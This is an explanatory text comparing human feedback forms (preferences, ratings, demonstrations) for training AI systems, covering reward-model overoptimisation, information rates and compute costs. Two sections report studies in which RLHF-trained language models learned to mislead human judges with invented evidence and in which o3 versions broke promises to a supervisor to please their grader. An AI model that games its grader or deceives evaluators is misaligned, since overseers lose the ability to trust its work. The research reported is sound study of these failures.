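The clearest early test on language models was in summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with Reddit posts that included short summaries by the posters themselves. They trained language models to imitate these summaries, had paid labellers compare pairs of summaries, and trained a reward model on the labellers' choices. They then improved the imitation-trained models with reinforcement learning.

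Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to those the posters had written 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a cloned model ten times the size. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences did better still, but it also wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to like. After the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time.

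This shows that an agent trained on preferences can beat the demonstrations it started from. It doesn't show that the agent wrote better than the labellers could have, because the demonstrations came from ordinary Reddit users summarising their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison. The labellers were carefully trained and agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

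*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes a similar experience. Many of the developers at first preferred to train on written examples. They found that even skilled annotators varied a lot in how well they wrote, and that a model trained on their answers learned from the bad ones as well as the good. They thought the model could write no better than the most skilled annotators. Zhang and colleagues' proof implies an even lower cap, the annotators' average, if the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1.

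The Llama 2 developers give two reasons why comparisons worked better. Annotators disagreed less when comparing answers than when writing them, so the reward model quickly learned to give the worst kinds of answer low scores. The language model also sometimes wrote in ways that even the best annotators might not have thought of, but they could still recognise the better of two such answers. This is weaker evidence than the summarisation study because the developers observed it during development, not in a controlled experiment.

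### Too much optimisation of a reward model

A reward model is trained on only a sample of the judge's choices, so it will be wrong about some behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies to optimise such a model more and more strongly. Labellers judged that the summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model predicted that they were still improving.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of this curve. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and recorded the gold score.

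They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

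Here $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the benefit. Both depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of feedback.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 answers to choose from, where the gold score has risen by 1. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises the reward model's score further, but the gain in gold score falls to 0.66. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula for this method from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

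Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, probably because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of predicted score then brings on average

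$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of a true point. If the two variances are equal, half of each point is real. The true score rises more slowly than the prediction but never falls. Since the gold score did fall, the noise must have been of a different kind, or the reward model must have had systematic errors that optimisation could exploit.

Methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model have the same overoptimization problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

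### How much more feedback raises the ceiling

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the divergence from the starting policy, the expected gain over that policy is at most

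$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant, and the policy can at best choose the highest of these. The highest of many random draws increases very slowly with their number. If every answer is relevant, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much feedback raises the maximum by less than 40 percent.

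The formula also shows how far to optimise. Letting the policy move further than the logarithm of the number of comparisons brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. This limit rises only slowly as the number of comparisons grows.

The assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic, since a real reward model can generalize from one answer to similar ones. Even so, the predicted shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the answers in these experiments, so the comparisons contain none of the systematic mistakes people make.

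### When the judge is wrong

More comparisons bring a reward model closer to the judge's opinion, which helps only if the judge is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

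For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model of people's judgements about such arguments, and another with a reward model of general preferences from a public website. For programming, they had too few human judgements. They found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. After training, 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

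| Task and training signal | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | People's error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved of the models' work more often after training, but the work was hardly more often correct. In the first row, their judgments after training were less accurate than a coin toss. They had not become careless, since readers still used the full three minutes and the students wrote slightly more tests.

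The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. The learning algorithm could therefore improve the work, and the feedback was at fault.

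These results weaken Leike and colleagues' argument that explanations make answers easier to judge, because each answer in the reading task came with an explanation. However, readers had only three minutes, whereas the groups of three to five people who had established the correct answers had no time limit. More time would presumably raise the ceiling found in this experiment. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and researchers would have to repeat the study with stronger models to know whether they mislead people more or less.

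Leike and colleagues suggest raising the limit on how good an agent can become by giving the human judge assistants. Judging a novel is slow, but one trained agent could summarise the plot and another could check character development. A person with this help could train an agent to write better novels, and that agent might in turn help judge something harder. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up from one stage to the next.

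### Models that side with the grader

An agent can also come to pursue its grader's approval for its own sake. While the grader rewards what the developers want, this looks the same as doing the task for the right reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to tell these motives apart in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

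Two copies of each version trained on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly favored the grader over users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the models' choices changed much less during training.

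Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The documents about the grader shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

Automated graders provided the feedback in o3's training, so the study does not show that human preferences have the same effect. The invented documents may also have influenced the models in other ways, since both sets reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version. But the results suggest that an agent can learn to follow its grader's standard even when it knows the developers want something else. A high score would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when the grader makes mistakes or is absent.

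### Scalar rewards that score outcomes or prescribe actions

When a person rates whole attempts, an agent trained on scalar rewards can become about as good as one trained on preferences, because it can find its own way to a high rating. But a fixed scale has a maximum. In the summarisation study, labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 and gave the best model's summaries a 7 in 45 percent of cases. Those ratings can't show which of the top summaries are better, but comparing two of them could.

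An agent can't become as good when it treats the trainer's score as a judgment of which action to take. Suppose a beginner trains a chess program by scoring each move, and the program sacrifices its queen in a way that would win the game ten moves later. She sees only the lost queen and punishes the move. Under TAMER, the agent predicts low approval for the sacrifice and stops playing it, and under COACH the sacrifice becomes less likely. If she had rated only finished games, she would have rewarded the win without understanding the sacrifice, although the agent would have needed many more games to learn which moves had led to the win.

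A trainer who scores actions must foresee their consequences, but she doesn't have to be able to perform the actions herself. This helps explain why most of the people who taught Deep TAMER to bowl ended up with an agent that outscored them. They also waited to see how many pins fell before giving feedback, so they were scoring outcomes as much as actions.

In Tetris, however, where the consequences of placing a piece can appear much later, the original TAMER agents ended up playing far worse than the best methods that learned from the game itself. The trainers' limited foresight is probably only part of the reason, because people had trained the agents for only a few games and the model was simple.

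## How much a person can communicate per hour, and how reliably

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person comparing clips conveys only a few hundred bits per hour. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Whether other forms of feedback convey more depends on how much information one answer can contain, how quickly people answer, and how often they are wrong.

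### The information in one answer

A person who picks one of $k$ equally likely options, and never makes a mistake, conveys $\log_2 k$ bits.

| Answer | Options | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two clips | 2 | 1 |
| Choice between two clips, with ties allowed | 3 | 1.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration of 25 steps, with 18 possible actions each | $18^{25}$ | 104 |

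The last row uses the clip length (25 steps) and the number of actions (18) from the Atari experiments. Each step can convey up to $\log_2 18 \approx 4.17$ bits, so a clip can convey up to about 104 bits.

Real answers convey less. The information that an answer gives about the person's goal is

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{goal}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the answer is before the person gives it. The second is how uncertain it would still be to someone who already knew the goal. If either clip is equally likely to be the better one and the person is right with probability $p$, this becomes

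$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A person who is right 90 percent of the time conveys 0.53 bits per comparison, and one who is right 75 percent of the time conveys 0.19. The loss is large because nobody knows which answers are wrong. At 75 percent accuracy, a person needs more than five comparisons to convey as much as a single error-free one.

Ratings lose information in the same way. Suppose all ten levels are equally likely, and a person gives the right level half the time and each of its two neighbours a quarter of the time. Her mistakes then remove 1.5 of the 3.3 bits a rating could carry, leaving about 1.8. If she uses only levels 6, 7 and 8, she conveys at most 1.6 bits per rating, even without mistakes.

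### Why most of a demonstration's bits say little about the goal

A 25-step demonstration contains 104 bits only if all 18 actions are equally likely at every step. But players usually hold the joystick in one position for several steps. If a player repeats the previous action 90 percent of the time and otherwise switches to one of the other 17 at random, the demonstration contains only about 25 bits. In Pong, where the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still, the same rate of repetition gives about 15 bits.

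Many of these bits are unrelated to what the player wants. She may steer around an enemy on the left or the right, or press a key a moment early. Someone who knew her goal exactly still could not predict such details, so these bits add equally to both terms of the formula and cancel out.

A demonstration also can't convey more about the goal than there is to know. In the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm had to find the right reward function among 1,000 candidates. If all of them are equally likely, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, so a demonstration of any length can convey at most about 10 bits about the goal.

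The remaining bits can still be useful because they show the agent how to carry out the task. A cloned policy has to learn this, while an agent trained on preferences has to find it out through practice.

### From bits per answer to bits per hour

Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 comparisons an hour, at which a person conveys at most 750 bits an hour, ignoring ties. Their annotators' error rate of 5 to 10 percent reduces this maximum to between 400 and 535 bits, which agrees with the estimate of a few hundred. The total is lower still if the reward model could have predicted some of the answers. When a well-calibrated model predicts with 95 percent confidence which clip a person will choose, the answer conveys at most 0.29 bits.

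An hour of play at 15 steps per second contains 54,000 actions, or up to 225,000 bits, which is 300 times the maximum for an hour of comparisons. Yet adding demonstrations typically only halved the human time needed. If all these bits were useful, a few minutes of demonstrations would be worth more than a full day of comparisons.

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly people give ratings and preferences. They had 20 people teach simulated robots, with each person working on one of three tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between two clips, with the order of the two sessions randomized. Clips lasted one to two seconds. People gave about 840 ratings per hour (14.0 per minute) and 520 preferences per hour (8.7 per minute). With only two rating levels, both kinds of answer convey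 at most one bit, so ratings could convey more information per hour only because they were faster. On Cheetah, a running robot, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

However, a two-level rating conveys a full bit only if half of the clips are good. Early in training, almost all clips are bad. If 95 percent are bad, a rating conveys 0.29 bits on average, while a comparison of two bad clips can convey up to one bit by showing which is less bad. White and colleagues acknowledge that such lopsided ratings can harm learning.

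In their study, ratings still produced agents at least as good as those trained on preferences on the two tasks with a hidden reward function. On the third task, both forms of feedback taught Hopper to do a backflip. Participants found comparing clips more demanding and discouraging than giving ratings, although they liked the two methods equally. Only six or seven people worked on each task, and one rating session on Cheetah went very badly, so the evidence is stronger on speed than on performance.

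More rating levels would raise the maximum if people can tell the levels apart. One of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using scales with two to eight levels, with three training runs for each scale. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight. White and colleagues think that having too many levels makes it hard to give each one a clear meaning.

### Demonstrations can be quicker than comparisons

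A demonstration seems to ask more of a person than a choice between two clips. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested this with 144 online participants. Half of them taught a computer to land a spacecraft upright between two flags, and the other half taught it to caption photographs. Each person gave four kinds of feedback, with five questions for each:

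- a demonstration, by flying the spacecraft with four keys or typing a caption
- a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for one landing or caption
- a choice between two landings or captions
- a selection of the best part of a flight, or of the parts of a photograph that justified its caption.

In the landing task, choosing between two flights took significantly longer than flying the spacecraft or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people were less confident in their choices. Selecting the best part of a flight took longest, and people found it the most frustrating. In the captioning task, selecting parts of the photograph was the slowest. There was no clear difference in speed between choosing a caption, writing one, and giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but people were most confident when they wrote the caption themselves.

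To measure mental effort, Koppol and colleagues also had people press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the main task takes more attention. In the landing task, people reacted more slowly when flying than when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although they did not say that flying took more effort. Of the four kinds of feedback, people ranked demonstrations first for landing and thumbs-up or thumbs-down first for captions.

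These results agree with White and colleagues that judging one clip is faster than comparing two. They also show that demonstrations can be quick, at least when the controls are simple and a flight takes no longer to perform than to watch. But Koppol and colleagues measured people's speed and experience, not what an agent could learn from their feedback, and an agent may learn very little from a quick demonstration that ends in a crash.

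### Stars against pairs on a real robot

Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, came to a different conclusion from White and colleagues. At Bielefeld University, 30 people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. An experimenter had guided the robot by hand through the starting movement, which just missed the cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other watched two attempts and chose the better one. Teaching ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

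A star rating conveys up to 2.3 bits per attempt. A choice between two attempts conveys at most one bit, or half a bit per attempt, so stars could in principle convey more than four times as much. Yet the robot learned faster from choices. It first hit the cup after 19 attempts on average with choices and 36 with stars, and it hit the cup in 30 percent of attempts with choices and 18 percent with stars. Both groups took about seven minutes, and they did not differ significantly in how they experienced the teaching.

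Interviews suggest one reason is that several people in the star group changed their scale as they went. They first gave five stars when the ball came close to the rim, and later only when it went in, so an early near miss could get the same rating as a later hit. People who chose between two attempts mostly just compared how close the ball had come to the cup.

The groups also used different learning algorithms, so Hindemith and colleagues repeated the experiment without people. A pair of cameras measured how far the ball missed the cup. The algorithm for ratings received these distances, while the one for choices received only which attempt had come closer. In 30 runs each, the algorithm for ratings now had more hits, 25 percent against 19 percent. The researchers concluded that people had been better at choosing than at rating. That is probably right, but an exact distance contains more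 information than a rating of one to five stars, so the camera test doesn't show how well the algorithm would have learned from perfectly consistent star ratings.

Several differences in design could explain why ratings did better in one study and choices in the other. White and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of time, so people who rated clips could give 60 percent more answers. Hindemith and colleagues limited the number of attempts, and the robot had to carry out each one, so a quick rating saved little time. White and colleagues showed people examples of good and bad behaviour beforehand and then asked for only two levels. Hindemith and colleagues deliberately did not show the right movement, so people had to work out what each of the five levels meant. White and colleagues' reward model also learned from all the ratings together, while the star algorithm used each batch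 of ten ratings for a single update, and people did not know their ratings were batched.

A third option is to ask for a choice and a number together, as Whitfill and Slocum did when they asked what people would pay for the better answer. Answering both questions took only slightly longer than making a plain comparison.

### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Researchers measure the amount of feedback more often than its quality. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which people trained robots. Eight counted the pieces of feedback, but only two measured whether it was correct.

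One way to check reliability is to collect two kinds of feedback on the same behaviour. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, did this with 500 pairs of answers by a small language model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item and checked whether the answer with the higher rating was also the one people preferred. The two methods gave different results for 59 percent of pairs.

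This overstates the disagreement, because it includes pairs that tied under one method but not the other, which made up 45 percent of all pairs. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14 percent. Still, when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others who had answered the same question. They counted half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 63 percent agreement. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons is also 63 percent. The two results aren't quite equivalent, because the second combines three people's judgements on both sides, which should make them more reliable than one person's. But they suggest that switching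 between ratings and comparisons added less disagreement than the 59 percent figure implies.

The feedback format itself probably added to the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs of answers in both formats, and its ratings and comparisons differed for 58 percent of them, although the judge was the same. Explanations from the human annotators suggest that people may notice different qualities when they have a second answer to compare. In one case, those who compared two answers preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked down the detailed one because it was dense and did not follow the instructions.

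The form of feedback used in evaluation can also affect how good a trained model appears to be. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on ratings raised the success rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. A test that uses only comparisons may therefore exaggerate the advantage of training on comparisons. White and colleagues and Hindemith and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring success with a hidden reward function or by counting hits.

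### Estimating how reliable each form is

Researchers often set the rationality coefficient $\beta$ to the same value, usually 1, for every form of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues argue for estimating it separately for each form, because the same person may answer comparisons almost perfectly but struggle with the controls when giving a demonstration.

Their method is to tell a person what the reward function is, ask for feedback that follows it, and find the $\beta$ that makes this feedback most probable. For comparisons between clips whose returns differ by $\Delta$, a person who is right with probability $p$ has

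$$\beta = \frac{1}{\Delta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\Delta = 1$, someone who is right 75 percent of the time has a $\beta$ of 1.1, and someone who is right 95 percent of the time has a $\beta$ of 2.9.

Overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly chooses a clip whose return is lower by 1. If the algorithm assumes $\beta = 1$, the choice has a 27 percent probability under the true reward function, so that function remains plausible. If it assumes $\beta = 10$, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues proved that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Underestimating $\beta$ mostly makes the algorithm too cautious. If the person never makes mistakes, no other reward function explains her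 choices better than the true one, whatever $\beta$ the algorithm assumes.

In simulations with five pieces of feedback, estimating $\beta$ led to much better results than assuming $\beta = 1$ when the simulated people made many mistakes. It also helped when they were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, although the formula does not describe these biases exactly. It didn't help when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because no single value of $\beta$ describes that error well.

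Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world where the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating $\beta$ improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which form of feedback to ask for. The study was small, and the slippery controls ensured that the two forms would differ in reliability. It is also hard in practice to get people to adopt a reward function they have been given.

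### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

A demonstration can be more informative than a comparison because the demonstrator chooses from so many options, but Ghosal and colleagues found that it is only when people are reliable enough. When $\beta$ was low, the best comparison conveyed more than the best demonstration, even with the same $\beta$ for both.

A simple example shows why. A robot can stop at any of 100 places, four of which are marked. A person wants it to stop at one particular marked place, which is equally likely to be any of the four. Stopping there has a return of 1, and stopping anywhere else has a return of 0. With $\beta = 10$, a demonstrator nearly always goes to the right place and conveys 2.0 bits, while a comparison between two marked places conveys 0.5 bits. With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator stops at an unmarked place 94 percent of the time, which reveals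 nothing about the goal. The comparison then conveys more than the demonstration, 0.08 bits against 0.01, because it excludes the 96 unmarked places.

Demonstrations usually come first and comparisons later, but if the controls are difficult enough, comparisons may be more informative from the start. This is true only if the agent already produces behaviour worth comparing.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

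A well-chosen comparison can convey several times as much as a random one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely reward functions and a person who never makes mistakes. If every question splits the remaining candidates in half, ten questions identify the right one. If the typical question splits them 90 to 10, each answer conveys only 0.47 bits, and it takes about 21 questions. If the person is right just 75 percent of the time, answers to even the best questions convey only 0.19 bits each, and more than 50 are needed.

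To find good questions, an algorithm can calculate the expected information gain of each possible pair. Let $p_i$ be the probability, according to candidate reward function $i$, that the person will choose the first clip, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $N$ equally likely candidates. The expected gain is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i).$$

If two clips are nearly identical, every candidate predicts a 50 percent chance that the person will prefer the first. The answer is as uncertain as it can be, but the information gain is zero because the person would be guessing. If every candidate predicts 99 percent, the gain is also zero, because they all predict the same answer. But if half the candidates predict 95 percent and the other half 5 percent, the gain is 0.71 bits. The best questions are therefore those for which the candidates' predictions differ but the person will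 find the answer easy.

The same calculation can choose between forms of feedback, as in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, but it needs a good estimate of $\beta$ for each form. Otherwise, the algorithm may keep choosing demonstrations even when the person can't control the robot. Ghosal and colleagues did not account for how long each answer takes. If a demonstration conveys 2 bits in a minute and a comparison conveys 0.5 bits in seven seconds, an hour of demonstrations yields 120 bits and an hour of comparisons about 260.

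Results in practice are mixed. Choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed did not reliably help in the robot and Atari experiments. For language models, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) warns that random pairs are often redundant or uninformative when labels are scarce. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents two selection methods that consistently produced better reward models than existing methods did.

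Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and found almost no benefit from actively selecting pairs rather than choosing them at random. Their selection method also made each round of asking and training take about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern language model's own answers are varied enough for random pairs to teach it well. The one clear benefit of selection was stability on one task, where the weakest model lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but not with selected ones.

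Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which differs from the formula above. It selected prompts on which the model's predictions were uncertain, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. The model already predicts a clear preference for these pairs, so a label is informative mainly when that prediction is wrong. AI judges provided all the labels. The extra computation isn't worthwhile when labels are easy to get, but it could be when each label takes a person several minutes.

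### Letting people choose what to say

People can also help choose which comparisons to make. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts each trained an agent with two tools, for 21 minutes per tool. One tool showed them pairs of clips, and the other let them explore the agent's behaviour and compare groups of clips. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten cases. This is weak evidence, because if the tools were equally good, the group tool would still do better in seven or more cases about 17 percent of the time. Everyone also used the group tool second, after some practice.

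The timing of feedback can also matter. Coroiu and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment in which people judged how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback when the system asked for it, and others whenever they wanted to. The unprompted feedback corresponded better to how safe people later said they had felt. An algorithm that selects questions based on its uncertainty may not ask at the moment when a person feels that the robot has come too close.

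## What each form of feedback costs in computation

Behavioural cloning needs one round of supervised learning. Methods that learn a reward function must also train a policy to maximise it, which usually takes far more computation than processing the feedback.

### What the computer has to run

| Method | What the computer runs | When people work |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | One supervised fit, with no environment | Before training |
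| Classical inverse reinforcement learning | A whole reinforcement-learning problem for every update of the reward function | Before training |
| Preferences with a reward model | A supervised fit of the reward model, then reinforcement learning | Before or during training |
| Scalar rewards used directly, as in TAMER and COACH | A small update after each piece of feedback | Throughout training |

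Classical inverse reinforcement learning needs the most computation because the agent must learn a good policy for each version of the reward function. If the reward function is updated 100 times and each version requires a million steps of practice, the total is 100 million steps. Adversarial imitation avoids the maximum-entropy method's sum over all trajectories and in practice improves the policy a little at a time, but the agent must still practise throughout training.

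Fitting a reward model to preferences doesn't require solving a reinforcement-learning problem. A developer can fit the model once and train one policy on it, or keep refitting it while the policy learns. Updates from direct scalar rewards need so little computation that they can run in real time, but the agent can't practise faster than its trainer can watch.

### Starting from the demonstrator's situations

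*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* proves that the practice classical methods require can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With four actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion paths, and if only one earns a reward, the agent may have to try a large share of them. The demonstrations already show where the good path goes, but classical methods use them to choose the reward function and not to guide the search.

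The paper's remedy is to start the agent's practice in situations from the demonstrations. One version works backwards:

1. The agent starts where the demonstrator was at the last step and learns which action to take there.
2. It then starts one step earlier, tries an action, and lets the policy it has just learned finish the task.
3. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the beginning.

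At each stage the agent has only one new decision to learn. For $T$ steps, $|A|$ actions and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the practice needed per stage is at most proportional to

$$\frac{T^3 |A|^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This can still be a lot of practice, but it no longer grows exponentially.

The drawback is that the agent learns what to do only in situations the demonstrator reached. An early mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, so the bound on its lost return grows with $T^2$, like the older bound for cloning, rather than with $T$, like the bound for classical inverse reinforcement learning. A compromise called FILTER starts some attempts from the demonstrator's situations and the rest from the normal starting point.

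In four of five simulated tasks, FILTER found good policies with much less practice than a strong version of adversarial imitation. Starting all attempts from the demonstrator's situations worked better in mazes, where exploration is harder, while starting only half of them there worked better on walking robots. Cloning alone could match the demonstrator on the original walking tasks, so the extra computation would have brought little benefit. The researchers therefore made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one.

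The method also needs a simulator that can start from any situation, and it is hard to place a real robot mid-stride. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) avoids this problem by letting a cloned policy act first, which brings the robot roughly to where the demonstrator had been. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, adding the demonstrations to the stored experience the agent learns from.

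### What language models cost to train

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the computation per token for training a language model with $N$ parameters. Supervised training takes about $6N$ operations. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the answers it trains on, takes about $10N$: $2N$ to write the token, $2N$ to check its probability under the starting model, and $6N$ to update the policy. The $10N$ doesn't include running a reward model.

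Per token, reinforcement learning therefore uses less than twice as much computation as cloning. The number of tokens makes a larger difference. If the model writes eight answers to a prompt, each as long as a human demonstration, reinforcement learning uses about $80N$ operations for every $6N$ that cloning would use. Generating answers also uses the hardware inefficiently, because the model produces one token at a time. Partly for this reason, *EngGPT2* (2026) used well under 10 percent of its chips' capacity during the stages after pretraining.

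The best-known figures for the computation used in training with human feedback come from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports them in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Training stage, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
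|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

Reinforcement learning itself probably took only about twice as much computation as cloning, although these figures put it at 12 times as much. Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went on ordinary pretraining text. The researchers mixed in eight examples of it for every answer the model wrote, to keep the model from losing other abilities. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, this text took about 51 petaflop/s-days, leaving 9 for reinforcement learning itself. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives a similar outside estimate for the preference stage of about 0.2 percent of pretraining, or 7 petaflop/s-days.

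Training the reward model took even less computation. It had only 6 billion parameters, and labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Even if every prompt had nine answers and each answer filled the context, training would have taken less than 0.3 petaflop/s-days. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, but the reward model had to process each answer only once.

### Longer reinforcement-learning runs

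Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of computation in some projects. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that pretraining and related stages took about 47 days for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and everything afterwards took nine days. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the final reinforcement-learning runs took about five of those nine days. The developers later continued the best run for 21 days on 224 graphics processors (GPUs), which used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 11 percent of what pretraining had used.

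*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports two training runs on 512 GPUs, lasting about 198 and 80 hours. Together they used about 142,000 GPU-hours, 5 percent of the 2.66 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pretraining the underlying model. Both projects relied heavily on rewards that a program could compute, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer was correct. A reward model trained on human preferences might not support such long runs, because the policy eventually starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

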